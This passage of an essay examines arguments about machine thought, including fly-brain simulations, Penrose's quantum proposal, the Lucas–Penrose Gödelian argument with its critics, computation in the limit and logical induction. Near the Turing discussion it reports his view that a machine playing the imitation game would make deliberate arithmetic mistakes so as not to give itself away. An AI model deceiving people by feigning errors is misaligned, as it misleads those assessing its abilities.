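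Training makes such results harder to interpret, because a sufficiently flexible program can learn to move a body whatever wiring it starts with. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly's wiring into a trained controller, so its results can't be attributed to the wiring alone. After the male map appeared, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined those whose code he could find. He concluded that most do not demonstrate a full loop from sensation to movement, and that "we have not uploaded flies". The creator of the Beat Saber fly had trained it on one track, and it failed on others.

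The parity argument depends on why the simulations fall short, and the known gaps are mostly missing measurements. The wiring diagram doesn't record how synapses change with experience. In the data behind the untrained model, the cells that flies use to learn smells have 36.6 outgoing links on average, against about 200 in an earlier map, which suggests that the newer map missed many. The odour-learning model leaves out electrical coupling, a direct flow of current between neurons, because its equations cover only chemical synapses. But the standard equation for electrical coupling is simple (the current is proportional to the difference in voltage), so another program could include it. Computing power is not an obstacle at this scale, since *FPGAFly* (2026) runs a fly wiring diagram with 166,700 neurons on one chip.

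The evidence supports the claim that neurons obey laws a program can approximate, and it shows that crude approximations already yield some recognisable behaviour. But a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and flies are not generally intelligent, so the evidence does not show how much detail a simulated human brain would need.

### Does it matter that the brain is continuous?

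A digital computer moves between separate states, whereas the voltage in a neuron varies smoothly. Turing considered the objection that a discrete machine therefore cannot mimic the nervous system. He agreed that the nervous system is certainly not a discrete-state machine, and that a small error about the size of an incoming impulse may make a large difference to the size of the outgoing one.

Turing replied with the example of the differential analyser, a machine of his day that solved equations with continuously moving parts. A digital computer couldn't predict exactly which slightly inaccurate value of π the analyser would give. But it could imitate the analyser by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of, say, 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. An interrogator who saw only the answers would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

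The same reply works for brains if the aim is general intelligence, because the program then has to behave like a possible person rather than predict an actual one. A program that started with slightly wrong voltages would soon drift away from the person it was copying. It might choose soup where she chose salad, but she could also have chosen soup and would have been no less intelligent.

A more technical version of the objection draws on Hava Siegelmann's work in the 1990s, which showed that an idealised neural network can compute things no program can if its connection strengths are infinitely precise numbers. The endless digits of those numbers can store answers that no program could work out. To use them, the network must read digits arbitrarily far along, but real neurons are noisy. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that common kinds of noise limit such networks to what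 a machine with finite memory can compute.

Another objection is that a simulated brain would only simulate thinking, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Rapaport replies that some simulations produce the real thing, since a computer that composes in the style of Bach does write music, whatever its quality. This may not settle whether a simulated brain would be conscious. But general intelligence is a matter of competence, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on whether its author is simulated.

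### The price of rejecting parity

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose rejects the claim that a program could simulate everything the brain does. He argues from Gödel's theorem that human mathematical understanding is not computable, so he looked for an uncomputable process in physics. Ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't contain one, because a program can calculate the probabilities the theory gives for any experiment, though sometimes very slowly.

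Penrose therefore proposed new physics. In quantum mechanics a particle can be in a *superposition*, a combination of two states such as being here and being there. Penrose suggested that gravity ends every superposition by itself after a time of roughly *ħ*/*E*, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *E* measures the gravitational difference between the two states. A larger difference ends the superposition sooner. He estimated that this would take more than ten million years for a single neutron and about a twentieth of a second for a water droplet a thousandth of a millimetre in radius. He also conjectured that the outcome follows a law that no program can compute, rather than being random. With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that this process happens in microtubules, protein tubes that help give cells their shape and move material around inside them.

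Superpositions are unlikely to last long in the brain, because contact with a warm, wet environment quickly destroys them. In *Importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that they would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, while neural activity takes 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ seconds. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed his assumptions and recalculated the time for microtubules as 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which they thought certain conditions inside cells could extend. Physicists at the underground Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy searched for faint radiation predicted by a simple version of the theory that gravity collapses superpositions. In 2020 they announced that they had ruled that version out, although Penrose doesn't accept that his own proposal implies such radiation.

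Some evidence connects microtubules with consciousness. In 2024 researchers at Wellesley College reported that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. But microtubules have many ordinary functions in a neuron, and the finding has no bearing on whether anything in the brain is uncomputable.

Anyone who rejects parity in this way must believe that the brain sustains delicate quantum states, that gravity ends them, that the outcomes are uncomputable, and that neurons use those outcomes to think. Even then, the narrower conclusion of the parity argument would still hold, because the brain's parts would obey fixed laws. Penrose allows that people might one day build a device that uses the same physics, and would deny only that it was a computer.

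The logician Hao Wang had long conversations with Gödel in the early 1970s and reported his views in *From Mathematics to Philosophy* (1974). Gödel thought the argument that minds can do no more than machines needs two assumptions. The first is that the brain works basically like a digital computer, which he considered very likely. The second is that no mind exists separately from matter, which he called "a prejudice of our time". He expected science to refute the second assumption, perhaps by finding that there are too few nerve cells to perform the observable operations of the mind.

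The suggestion that the brain has too few neurons to account for human thought is testable, but neuroscientists have found no such shortage. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons with something like a hundred trillion connections, and nobody has identified a mental feat that demonstrably exceeds what they could do. A separate mind would also have to affect the brain, since people's thoughts influence what they say and write, so some neurons would have to depart from the laws that hold in the laboratory. The brain would have to affect the mind too, because strokes, alcohol and anaesthetics alter thought in regular ways.

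Other critics accept that the mind is physical but deny that a program can capture living things, for instance because organisms create new possibilities as they live. They need to show that capturing them is impossible in principle. Unpredictability alone is not enough, since programs can simulate realistic storms even though we cannot predict an actual storm a month ahead.

Even if the mind were not physical, that wouldn't rule out thinking machines. Turing discussed the theological claim that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to every human but to no animal or machine. He replied that this seriously limits God's power, since God could presumably give a soul to an elephant if it had a suitable brain. He added that building thinking machines would no more usurp God's power to create souls than having children does.

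## The argument from Gödel's theorem

If Penrose is right that people can recognise mathematical truths that no program could, the parity argument doesn't support the possibility of thinking machines, because the brain does something that computers can't. According to Copeland's *The Mathematical Objection* (2008), the logician Emil Post anticipated this idea in 1921, before Gödel's theorem. Post later wrote that once somebody has built a theorem-proving machine, we can always prove a theorem that the machine does not. Lucas made the argument famous in 1961.

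### Lucas's argument

Lucas aimed his argument at whatever machine a mechanist might propose as a model of the mind. Using the summary in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, we can put it in five lines:

1. Suppose that a certain machine is a complete model of my mind, so it produces exactly the truths of arithmetic that I can recognise.
2. The statements the machine produces are the theorems of some formal system F.
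3. If F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true but F does not prove it.
4. I can see that F's Gödel sentence is true.
5. So I can recognise a truth that the machine cannot produce, and it is not a complete model of my mind.

In 1990 Lucas described his argument as a "schema" for refuting any particular proposal. The mechanist names a machine, and Lucas finds a truth that it misses. A single difference is enough, and Lucas did not claim that minds are better than machines at everything. If the mechanist adds the missing truth to the machine, the result is a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. Adding a procedure that generates Gödel sentences forever doesn't help, because the new machine also corresponds to a formal system, which has its own Gödel sentence.

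Premise 2 is fairly easy to accept here, since the argument needs only some formal system that contains the machine's output. Premise 3 is Gödel's theorem, so the argument depends on premise 4. For an arbitrary F, a person who knows some logic can prove that if F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. But F can prove this conditional too, as long as it contains enough arithmetic. To do better than F, the person must also know that F is consistent.

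People have good reasons to think that many familiar systems are consistent. Gödel pointed out that ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but a stronger theory that also deals with sets of numbers can. A theory that adds sets of sets can prove the consistency of that one, and so on. Anyone who trusts these theories can therefore go beyond each of them in turn. But Lucas's argument requires people to go beyond the system that contains everything they could ever prove, including everything they could prove by steps of this kind.

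### Must we know that we are consistent?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam put this objection to Lucas in conversation before Lucas published. If F captures my reasoning, I can see that F's Gödel sentence is true only if I know that my reasoning is consistent. But if I am a consistent machine, then by the second incompleteness theorem I cannot establish its consistency by my own reasoning, and premise 4 is false. Lucas therefore cannot assume premise 4 without assuming that I am not such a machine. Turing had made a similar complaint in 1950, when he wrote that people had claimed the human intellect was free of such limits "without any sort of proof".

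Lucas granted that people contradict themselves, but he called these "mistakes rather than set policies". He also argued that an inconsistent machine following standard logic could end up asserting anything, whereas people would not. But a person might hold contradictory beliefs without ever drawing conclusions from the contradiction. A reasoner might also follow a logic in which contradictions don't imply everything.

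Lucas also argued that we can sometimes prove a system's consistency from outside. The logician Gerhard Gentzen did this for ordinary arithmetic, using a method that goes beyond arithmetic. As Lucas noted, the outside method must be consistent too. No one can step outside all of their own methods at once. Lucas also suggested that we may have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all, but that assumption could still be false.

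It is also hard to tell whether other systems are consistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gave the example of ordinary arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as an extra axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain program, which searches for a counterexample, never halts. If the hypothesis is false, the program halts, this can be proved in arithmetic by following the program's steps, and the enlarged system contradicts itself. If the hypothesis is true, the enlarged system proves only truths, so it is consistent. The system is therefore consistent if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and when Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether it was.

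That gap has since closed. Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude and published the proof on 20 November 2026. The formal version runs to 17 million lines of Lean. But Koellner's point never depended on this example. For every program there is a system that is consistent if and only if the program never halts, so anybody who could always tell whether a system is consistent could solve the halting problem, which no program can do. A defender of Lucas can't assume that people have this ability, even in principle, because that would assume the conclusion.

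In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with a sentence much like this one:

> Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence.

Consider the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, because he is asserting something that he says he can't consistently assert. The sentence is therefore true, and anyone else can consistently assert it. But nobody would conclude that Lucas's readers have a mental power that he lacks.

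A defender could reply that Whiteley's sentence is a trick that depends on naming Lucas, whereas a Gödel sentence is a statement of arithmetic. McCullough (1995), in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, offers a thought experiment that doesn't depend on a name. An experimenter gives a subject two buttons, marked "yes" and "no", and asks, "Will you push the 'no' button?" Either answer will be wrong, though the subject may know the right answer and be unable to express it. But suppose the experimenter replaces the buttons with probes that read the subject's beliefs directly and flash a "yes" or a "no" light. The question is now "Will the 'no' light flash?" If the subject believes that it won't, it flashes, and if the subject believes that it will, only the "yes" light flashes. A bystander can work out the right answer, but the subject, however hard they think, can't believe it without making it wrong.

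### Could we be a machine without knowing which one?

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that Lucas must also know which system he is dealing with. If the mind runs a program, that program is probably too complicated for anyone to understand well enough to apply Gödel's theorem to it. On Benacerraf's view, Lucas can conclude at most that either no formal system captures all human arithmetical ability, or people cannot comprehend the axioms of any system that does.

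Lucas replied that other mathematicians, and computers, could help him find the Gödel sentence. They could help him write it down, since we can construct the program G from the text of any program M by a routine procedure, however long the text is. But to see that "G never halts" is true, they would also have to know that M never prints a falsehood. Even a complete listing of a program with billions of lines may not reveal this.

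Penrose was more careful in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He first concluded only that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. This leaves open the possibility that they use a sound algorithm that they cannot recognise as sound. Penrose tried to make this possibility look implausible:

1. If a system F captures how mathematicians reason, F consists of axioms and rules of inference.
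2. Mathematicians can see that each axiom is true and each basic rule is valid, since they wouldn't rely on rules that they found "fundamentally dubious".
3. So they can see that F is sound, and that its Gödel sentence is true.
4. F cannot prove its Gödel sentence, so F does not capture how they reason.

In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, one of nine commentaries on the book in the journal *PSYCHE*, Chalmers (1995) objected to line 1. F might be a simulation of a whole brain, which works on a statement for a while and then answers "yes" or "no". Craig's method would supply a formal system with the same consequences, but its rules might be as complicated as the brain. Mathematicians could not check such rules one by one, but that wouldn't make their reasoning dubious.

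Chalmers also considered whether scientists could discover, by studying the brain, that F captures our reasoning. Suppose a mathematician learns this from a brain scan. If she is confident that her own reasoning is sound, she may infer that F is sound and that its Gödel sentence is true. But she has used information that came through her senses and was not part of F. A machine given the same information could make the same inference.

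Penrose (1996) replied that he had never called an unrecognisable sound algorithm logically impossible, only far-fetched. Such an algorithm would have to answer questions that the standard axioms of set theory leave open. Because these questions played no role in our ancestors' survival, he found it hard to see how natural selection could have produced the algorithm. He thought selection had instead favoured a general, non-computable ability to understand.

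Penrose is right that natural selection did not favour skill in set theory. But if people can do set theory because of a general ability that was useful for other things, that ability could be computable. Penrose offers a judgement of plausibility on this disputed question, not a proof.

### Penrose's new argument

*Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument, which appears mainly in a dialogue with an imaginary robot. Chalmers thought that most commentators had missed it, and Penrose agreed. It doesn't require anyone to examine F and see that it is sound. "I am F" is short for "F captures every method of mathematical proof that people could in principle use". The argument then goes:

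1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. I am supposing that this axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
4. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. I have now shown that if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. If I am F, then F can show this too. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ can prove its own Gödel sentence.
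6. But no sound system can prove its own Gödel sentence. So I am not F.

F could be any formal system, so it seems that no formal system captures what people can prove. Chalmers had presented the argument with the assumption that I *know* that I am F. Penrose replied that he needed only to suppose that I am F. This makes the conclusion stronger, because it rules out my being F at all, whereas Chalmers's version rules out only my discovering that I am F.

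Chalmers attributed the problem to line 2. By line 5, F must contain all the reasoning in lines 1 to 4, including the claim "my methods of proof are sound". So I must be able to establish this claim with the same certainty as a theorem. Building on a suggestion by McCullough, Chalmers showed that this certainty alone leads to a contradiction.

Take a reasoner who knows some arithmetic and can reflect on their own beliefs. When they become convinced of something, they can notice this, and they know that they draw simple logical conclusions. They are also certain that they never believe a contradiction. Gödel's method gives us a sentence H that is true if and only if the reasoner is *not* convinced of H. The reasoner can now think as follows:

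- Suppose I were convinced of H. I would notice that I was convinced of it. But H implies that I am not, so I would believe a contradiction.
- I never believe a contradiction. So I am not convinced of H.
- That is exactly the condition for H to be true. So H is true.

The reasoner is now convinced of H, and so believes a contradiction. This derivation doesn't assume that the reasoner is a program, so it would apply equally to an immortal soul that met the same conditions. The contradiction in Penrose's argument therefore does not show that "I am F" is false. Chalmers instead concludes that we may be sound but cannot know this beyond all doubt.

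Penrose replied that reasoners can be certain of their own soundness without contradiction if the subject matter is limited. He considered only sentences claiming that a particular program never halts, such as "G never halts". A reasoner who asserts all the true sentences of this kind, and nothing else, can privately reflect that they are always right. This leads to no contradiction because H is not a sentence of this kind, so they never have to assert it.

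This works for Penrose's imaginary reasoner, who is not a program, since no program can list all the truths of this kind. It doesn't help if the reasoner is a program, because we could then write a second program that runs every program the reasoner says will never halt, and halts if any of them does. The reasoner makes no such mistakes if and only if this second program never halts, and the claim that it never halts is a sentence of the permitted kind. So a mechanist can still blame the contradiction on the reasoner's certainty.

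Logicians have since tried to state Penrose's new argument precisely. It seems to need a notion of truth that applies to sentences containing the word "true". Without restrictions, this notion produces paradoxes such as "this sentence is not true", and Shapiro concluded in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* that the argument's premises are then inconsistent. The usual restrictions either make the reasoning invalid or require assumptions that a mechanist can reject.

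*Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of Penrose's argument. It also constructs a theory in which his overall strategy works, but finds the result implausible because it relies on a pathological feature of that theory. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner 2018) finds that the argument is invalid in a natural system with the required notions of truth and provability.

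### Feferman's corrections

In another of the *PSYCHE* commentaries, *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, the logician Solomon Feferman (1995) found several mistakes in the technical parts of the book. The one that Penrose considered most significant concerned omega-consistency, a condition stronger than consistency. It rules out, for example, the consistent systems that prove the false sentence "G halts". Penrose had written that the statement "F is omega-consistent" has the same simple form as "this program never halts", but it is logically more complex. He accepted the correction and used ordinary consistency in later printings.

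Feferman also noticed that Penrose used "sound" in two senses. In some places a sound system was one that never proves that a program runs forever when it actually halts, and in others it was one that proves no false statements about numbers at all. Penrose had also credited Rosser with a theorem of Gödel's.

Penrose also wrongly thought that a consistent system remains consistent when its Gödel sentence is added as an axiom. Feferman gave a counterexample, which consists of ordinary arithmetic plus the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent". This system is consistent because arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot refute the axiom. But adding the system's Gödel sentence, which amounts to "this system is consistent", makes it inconsistent. The system includes all of arithmetic, so the new axiom implies that arithmetic is consistent, which contradicts the false axiom.

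Feferman did not think these mistakes alone undermined Penrose's case. He too found it extremely implausible that the mind works by computation, but he thought Penrose's argument did nothing to support this view. In his view, the better evidence was that working mathematicians find proofs by a mixture of rough reasoning, insight and inspiration and check them afterwards, rather than searching mechanically through possible proofs.

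### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more cautious than Lucas or Penrose. In a lecture in 1951 he argued that at least one of two things must be true:

- The human mind, even within pure mathematics, "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine".
- Some problems about whole-number solutions of equations are *absolutely* unsolvable, meaning that no proof the human mind could conceive would settle them.

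Suppose that people can prove only true mathematical statements, and that some program prints exactly the statements they could ever prove, given unlimited time. The program then prints only truths, so by Gödel's theorem there is some truth it never prints. People can never prove this truth, and they can't prove its negation either, because the negation is false. So if the mind does not surpass every machine, some mathematical problem is absolutely unsolvable.

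Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and, like the mathematician David Hilbert, that people can in principle answer every mathematical question. He didn't claim to have proved either. Copeland notes that the second belief is the extra premise needed to get from Gödel's theorem to the conclusion that the mind is not a machine.

Without it, Gödel accepted that there might be a theorem-proving machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition. We might even discover it by observation, but we could not prove that it was equivalent or that it produced only true theorems. He added that if the mind were such a machine, it could not fully understand its own workings and might mistake this inability for boundlessness, which would explain why we feel we can always go one step further.

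Gödel thought that each alternative counted against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, it cannot be just the brain, which he took to be a finite machine. If some problems are absolutely unsolvable, he argued, mathematics is not merely a human creation, because creators know everything about what they create. But people invented chess without knowing whether either player could always force a win.

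In his paper on the early arguments, Koellner examined what we can prove about Gödel's two alternatives. He used a formal system with axioms for arithmetic, for truth and for what an idealised mind could prove. These axioms are generous to Lucas and Penrose. The idealised mind proves only truths, draws every logical consequence of what it has proved, and can prove that it has proved something. It even knows logical truths that have more symbols than the universe has particles. The main results, which are due to the logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson, are as follows:

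| Claim | Status in Koellner's system |
|---|---|
| Either the mind surpasses every machine or some problems are absolutely unsolvable | Provable |
| There is a particular machine that the mind knows itself to be | Refutable |
| The mind is equivalent to some machine | Not refutable |
| The mind knows that it is equivalent to some machine, but not which one | Not refutable |

The two middle rows show why Lucas's argument can seem convincing. I can know that some ticket will win a raffle without knowing which one. Similarly, I might be a machine without knowing which machine I am. Lucas and Penrose had good grounds for thinking that nobody can know themselves to be a particular sound machine. They inferred that nobody is a sound machine, which doesn't follow.

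Stronger assumptions might settle the matter, but the system already covers every assumption that Lucas and Penrose state explicitly in the early arguments. In his paper on the new argument, Koellner added a more flexible notion of truth. In the resulting system, Gödel's claim that at least one alternative holds is still provable, but neither alternative can be proved or refuted separately. Koellner is also sceptical of the whole debate because he doubts that the idea of an idealised mind is clear enough.

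### Beyond every oracle machine

If Penrose's argument worked, what else would it rule out? Turing described the *oracle machine*, which is more powerful than any computer. It is an ordinary computer connected to a black box, the "oracle", that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether any given ordinary program halts. A more powerful oracle could answer the same question about every machine that has the first oracle, and so on without end.

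We can repeat the argument for any of these machines. Let M be a sound oracle machine that prints sentences. We build G as before but give it M's oracle, so that it can run M. Then M never prints the true sentence "G never halts". If people's ability to see such truths shows that they are not computers, it also shows that they are not oracle machines.

Penrose conceded this in a later chapter of *Shadows of the Mind*. He wrote that his arguments work "equally well against an oracle-machine model" of mathematical understanding, and he called the conclusion "rather alarming". To avoid it, he suggested that human understanding need not be more powerful than oracle machines and could be "just different" from all of them. Perhaps people can solve some problems that computers can't, but not the whole halting problem.

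Copeland replied that whatever set of problems the mind can solve, some oracle machine solves exactly that set. The argument would then imply that the mind isn't equivalent to that machine either. Penrose also gave up Hilbert's optimism, which Gödel had relied on, when he allowed that people may not be able to solve every halting problem. In 1996 Penrose accepted that his missing theory would have to go beyond oracle machines too, and called understanding "something very mysterious".

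Lucas would not have minded this outcome, since he thought that science could never exhaust the human mind. It is much worse for Penrose, who wanted a scientific theory of consciousness. McCullough drew the conclusion more generally. Suppose scientists one day describe the brain in exact mathematical terms, whether or not the description is computable. We could then use it to construct a sentence that is true if and only if an idealised brain would never be certain of it. A brain that was certain of its own soundness would become certain of this sentence, which would make the sentence false and the brain unsound. So either we can't be certain of our own soundness or no mathematical theory of the brain is possible. If we can't be certain, Penrose's argument fails, and if no such theory is possible, his new physics can't explain the mind either. The argument doesn't count against computers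 in particular in either case.

### Defenders today

Most logicians who have studied these arguments reject them, but they still have defenders. In the essay *The Mind Is More Than A Machine*, the cognitive neuroscientist Azarian follows Penrose in arguing that mathematicians can see the truth of an unprovable sentence by attending to what its symbols mean. But attending to the meaning of F's Gödel sentence reveals only that, if F is consistent, F does not prove it. To know that the sentence is true, mathematicians must also know that F is consistent, as Putnam objected. Azarian also attributes to Gödel the remark that either mathematics is too big for the human mind or the mind is more than a machine, then concludes that the mind is more than a machine without ruling out the other possibility.

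Menuge (2025), in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, argues without relying on Gödel's theorem that people can notice when they are stuck in an infinite loop, whereas machines can't. His example is an index published by a colleague, with the entries "infinite loop: see vicious circle" and "vicious circle: see infinite loop", which readers soon give up on. But a program can also give up if it keeps a list of the entries it has visited and stops when one comes up again. Menuge considers adding a monitoring program of this sort, but argues that real insight requires consciousness. No program can detect every infinite loop, but nobody has shown that people can either.

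The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has not settled the dispute. It doesn't refute Lucas, who held only that each machine misses some truth, which need not be this one. Some critics of the proof share Penrose's concern with understanding. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must give people insight and be something they can share and understand. On that definition, 17 million lines that nobody understands may not count as a proof. But the definition concerns what people gain from a proof, whereas Lucas and Penrose needed to show that people can establish some truths that machines cannot.

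## Machines that make mistakes and correct them

Lucas's and Penrose's arguments both require a reasoner that never asserts a falsehood. Turing had already questioned that standard. Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes* traces the remark "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" to his lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947. In the same lecture, he noted that mathematicians blunder when they try out new techniques, and that we forgive them and give them another chance. He thought a machine that sometimes gave a wrong answer, where a cautious one would give none, deserved the same treatment.

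The sample conversation in Turing's 1950 paper includes a wrong answer. An interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about 30 seconds the player replies 105621, which is 100 too small. Turing doesn't point out the error there, but later in the paper he says that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would give it away.

The program G halts if and only if M prints "G never halts", so a sound M never prints this sentence. If M can err, it may print the sentence, which makes G halt and the sentence false. But M could also watch G halt and then retract the sentence. Rosser's version of the theorem covers reasoners that assert falsehoods, if they accept every logical consequence of what they accept and never contradict themselves. A reasoner that changes its mind asserts a sentence at one time and its negation at another, so neither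 version of the theorem applies to the whole record of its assertions.

### Right in the end

Here is a program, E, that changes its mind about whether other programs halt:

1. E receives a test program and prints "does not halt".
2. E runs the test program one step at a time.
3. If the test program halts, E prints "halts" and stops.

Suppose the test program counts to a million and halts. E's answer is wrong until the program halts and right afterward. If the test program searches for a number that is both odd and even, E's first answer is right and never changes. E revises its answer at most once, and its last answer is right for every program. No program that must give a single, final answer can be right for every program, because that would solve the halting problem.

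We can try to make E fail the way G made M fail. Let D be a program that runs E on D's own text, keeps running while E's current answer is "halts", and halts as soon as the answer is "does not halt". E's first answer is "does not halt", so D halts. E then detects that D has halted and changes its answer to "halts". D has already stopped, so it can't do the opposite of the new answer.

When E's screen shows "halts", the answer is final, but E may later change an answer of "does not halt". No general method can determine whether a "does not halt" answer is final. If one existed, we could wait until it identified E's answer as final, read the answer, and so solve the halting problem.

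*Discrete Transfinite Computation* (2014) credits this kind of procedure, now known as *computation in the limit*, to Putnam, who had objected to Lucas, and to the computer scientist E. Mark Gold. Both published on it in 1965. *Hypercomputation* (2012) describes Putnam's version as a procedure whose answer stops changing after finitely many steps. *Computing in the Limit* (2013) defines a computation in the limit as one that returns the last of finitely many guesses, whereas an ordinary search stops at the first number that passes a test.

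Some questions take more than one revision. To find out how many of the first thousand programs halt, a program can start with a guess of 0 and add one each time one of them halts. It may revise its guess up to a thousand times. If we knew the final number was 600, we could run all thousand programs until 600 had halted and conclude that the other 400 never would. Without knowing the final number, we can't tell whether a guess of 600 will change.

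The limit lemma, which *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) states in its modern form, shows that a program can decide in this way exactly those yes-or-no questions that a computer with an oracle for the halting problem could answer outright. An ordinary program that revises its answers can therefore eventually settle on the correct answer to any of these questions, but it never signals that an answer is final.

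### Systems that withdraw theorems

A formal system never retracts a theorem, because a proof remains valid whatever else is proved later. If the axioms turn out to be contradictory, people must change them. This happened with the axioms from which the logician Gottlob Frege had tried to derive arithmetic. In 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out that they implied a contradiction about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, and mathematicians then replaced them.

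In 1975 the logician Robert Jeroslow described *experimental logics*, systems in which what counts as a proof may change from one stage to the next. A program can check whether a text counts as a proof at a given stage. In the well-behaved cases, the theorems are the statements that have a proof at every stage from some point on. The dialectical systems in *Trial and error mathematics* (2018) are similar. Each keeps an ordered list of provisional axioms and replaces one when it leads to a contradiction with those before it. A system may keep replacing the axiom at one place in the list forever, in which case only the axioms before that place count.

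Such a system can do something that Gödel's theorem rules out for formal systems. No listable, consistent set of statements that includes ordinary arithmetic is *complete*, which would require it to contain each statement or its negation. But Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) explain in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that a program can compute a complete and consistent set in the limit. The program goes through the statements of arithmetic in a fixed order and provisionally accepts each one, while searching for proofs in the background. If the axioms and the earlier choices turn out to refute a statement, the program accepts its negation instead and reconsiders all the later choices. The first choice can change at most once, the second at most three times, and so on, so every choice eventually settles.

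The resulting set is complete, but some of its sentences are false. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Some formula does pick out each set that a program can compute in the limit, so the program's set can't be the set of true sentences. Suppose the first sentence in the order is "arithmetic is inconsistent". The program revises its beliefs only when it finds a contradiction, and by the second incompleteness theorem arithmetic can't refute this sentence, so the program accepts it and never withdraws it.

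Jeroslow proved more generally that if a well-behaved experimental logic is consistent and includes ordinary arithmetic, some true statement of the form "this program never halts" is not among its theorems. E escapes this result only because its claims are all about halting and it doesn't draw consequences from them. But Jeroslow also found that some experimental logics can prove a sentence expressing their own consistency, since their rules discard whatever leads to a contradiction.

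Mercier and colleagues doubt that being right in the limit is worth much. They point out that if a program computes the probabilities of mathematical and scientific statements only in the limit, there is no guarantee at any stage that its current figure is close, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also use methods that are exact only in the limit, but they know roughly how fast those methods converge. "For finite beings like us, a miss here is as good as a mile", Mercier and colleagues write. This is a good reason not to rely on such a program's current answer. But it doesn't count against machines in particular, since people's opinions about unsolved problems have no known rate of convergence either.

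### Pricing mathematical statements

A reasoner can also hold beliefs with different degrees of confidence. Ordinary probability theory handles this badly in mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so probability theory requires us to be as sure of it as we are that 1 + 1 = 2, even if we haven't worked it out.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats degrees of belief as market prices. A share in a statement is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day a program sets a price for every statement, and a separate process slowly publishes theorems derived from chosen axioms. Traders, which are simple, fast programs, buy and sell at the listed prices.

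If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" were always 50 cents, a trader could buy one share a day, spend only a limited amount before the proof appears, and then gain 50 cents every day forever. A *logical inductor* is a pricing method that prevents any fast trader from making unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues gave a program that sets prices this way. Each day it combines more and more traders into a single large one, then finds prices at which this large trader would gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because each trader's orders must vary smoothly with the price.

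It follows that every price eventually settles, since otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The price of each theorem approaches a dollar, often long before the proof appears. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all inputs. For large *n*, the statement that its *n*th output is 0, 1 or 2 costs almost a dollar by day *n*, even if computing that output would take centuries.

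For a statement that the axioms can neither prove nor refute, the price settles strictly between zero and a dollar. Suppose a trader with one dollar spends 50 cents on a share when the price drops below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it drops below 25, and so on. If the price settled at zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for a dollar. The axioms never refute the statement, so each share could still be worth a dollar, and the trader would have exploited the market. By the same argument, with selling in place of buying, the price can't settle at a dollar.

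"Arithmetic is consistent" is a statement of this kind for a logical inductor that uses the axioms of arithmetic, so its price settles below a dollar. But for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the price on day *n* of the more limited claim "no proof of a contradiction has *f*(*n*) symbols or fewer" approaches a dollar as *n* increases. Similarly, if the axioms can neither prove nor refute "G halts", its price settles above zero, but the price of "G halts within *f*(*n*) steps" approaches zero.

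Prices also help with sentences about the reasoner itself. McCullough's subject, whose beliefs control the lights, makes any answer wrong by believing it. The corresponding sentence in a market is true if and only if its own price on day *n* is below 80 cents. If the price were clearly lower, traders would buy, and if it were clearly higher, they would sell. As *n* grows, the price gets so close to 80 cents that no fast trader can predict which side it will fall on.

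Garrabrant and colleagues say that their method is not intended for practical use and has "abysmal runtime". It tries every fast trading strategy by brute force, and nobody can direct it to concentrate on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. Its guarantees concern the long run, so someone could set every price to zero on day 23 and it would still qualify as a logical inductor. No program can compute how long a theorem's price will take to come within a given distance of a dollar. If one could, we could use it to decide which sentences are provable.

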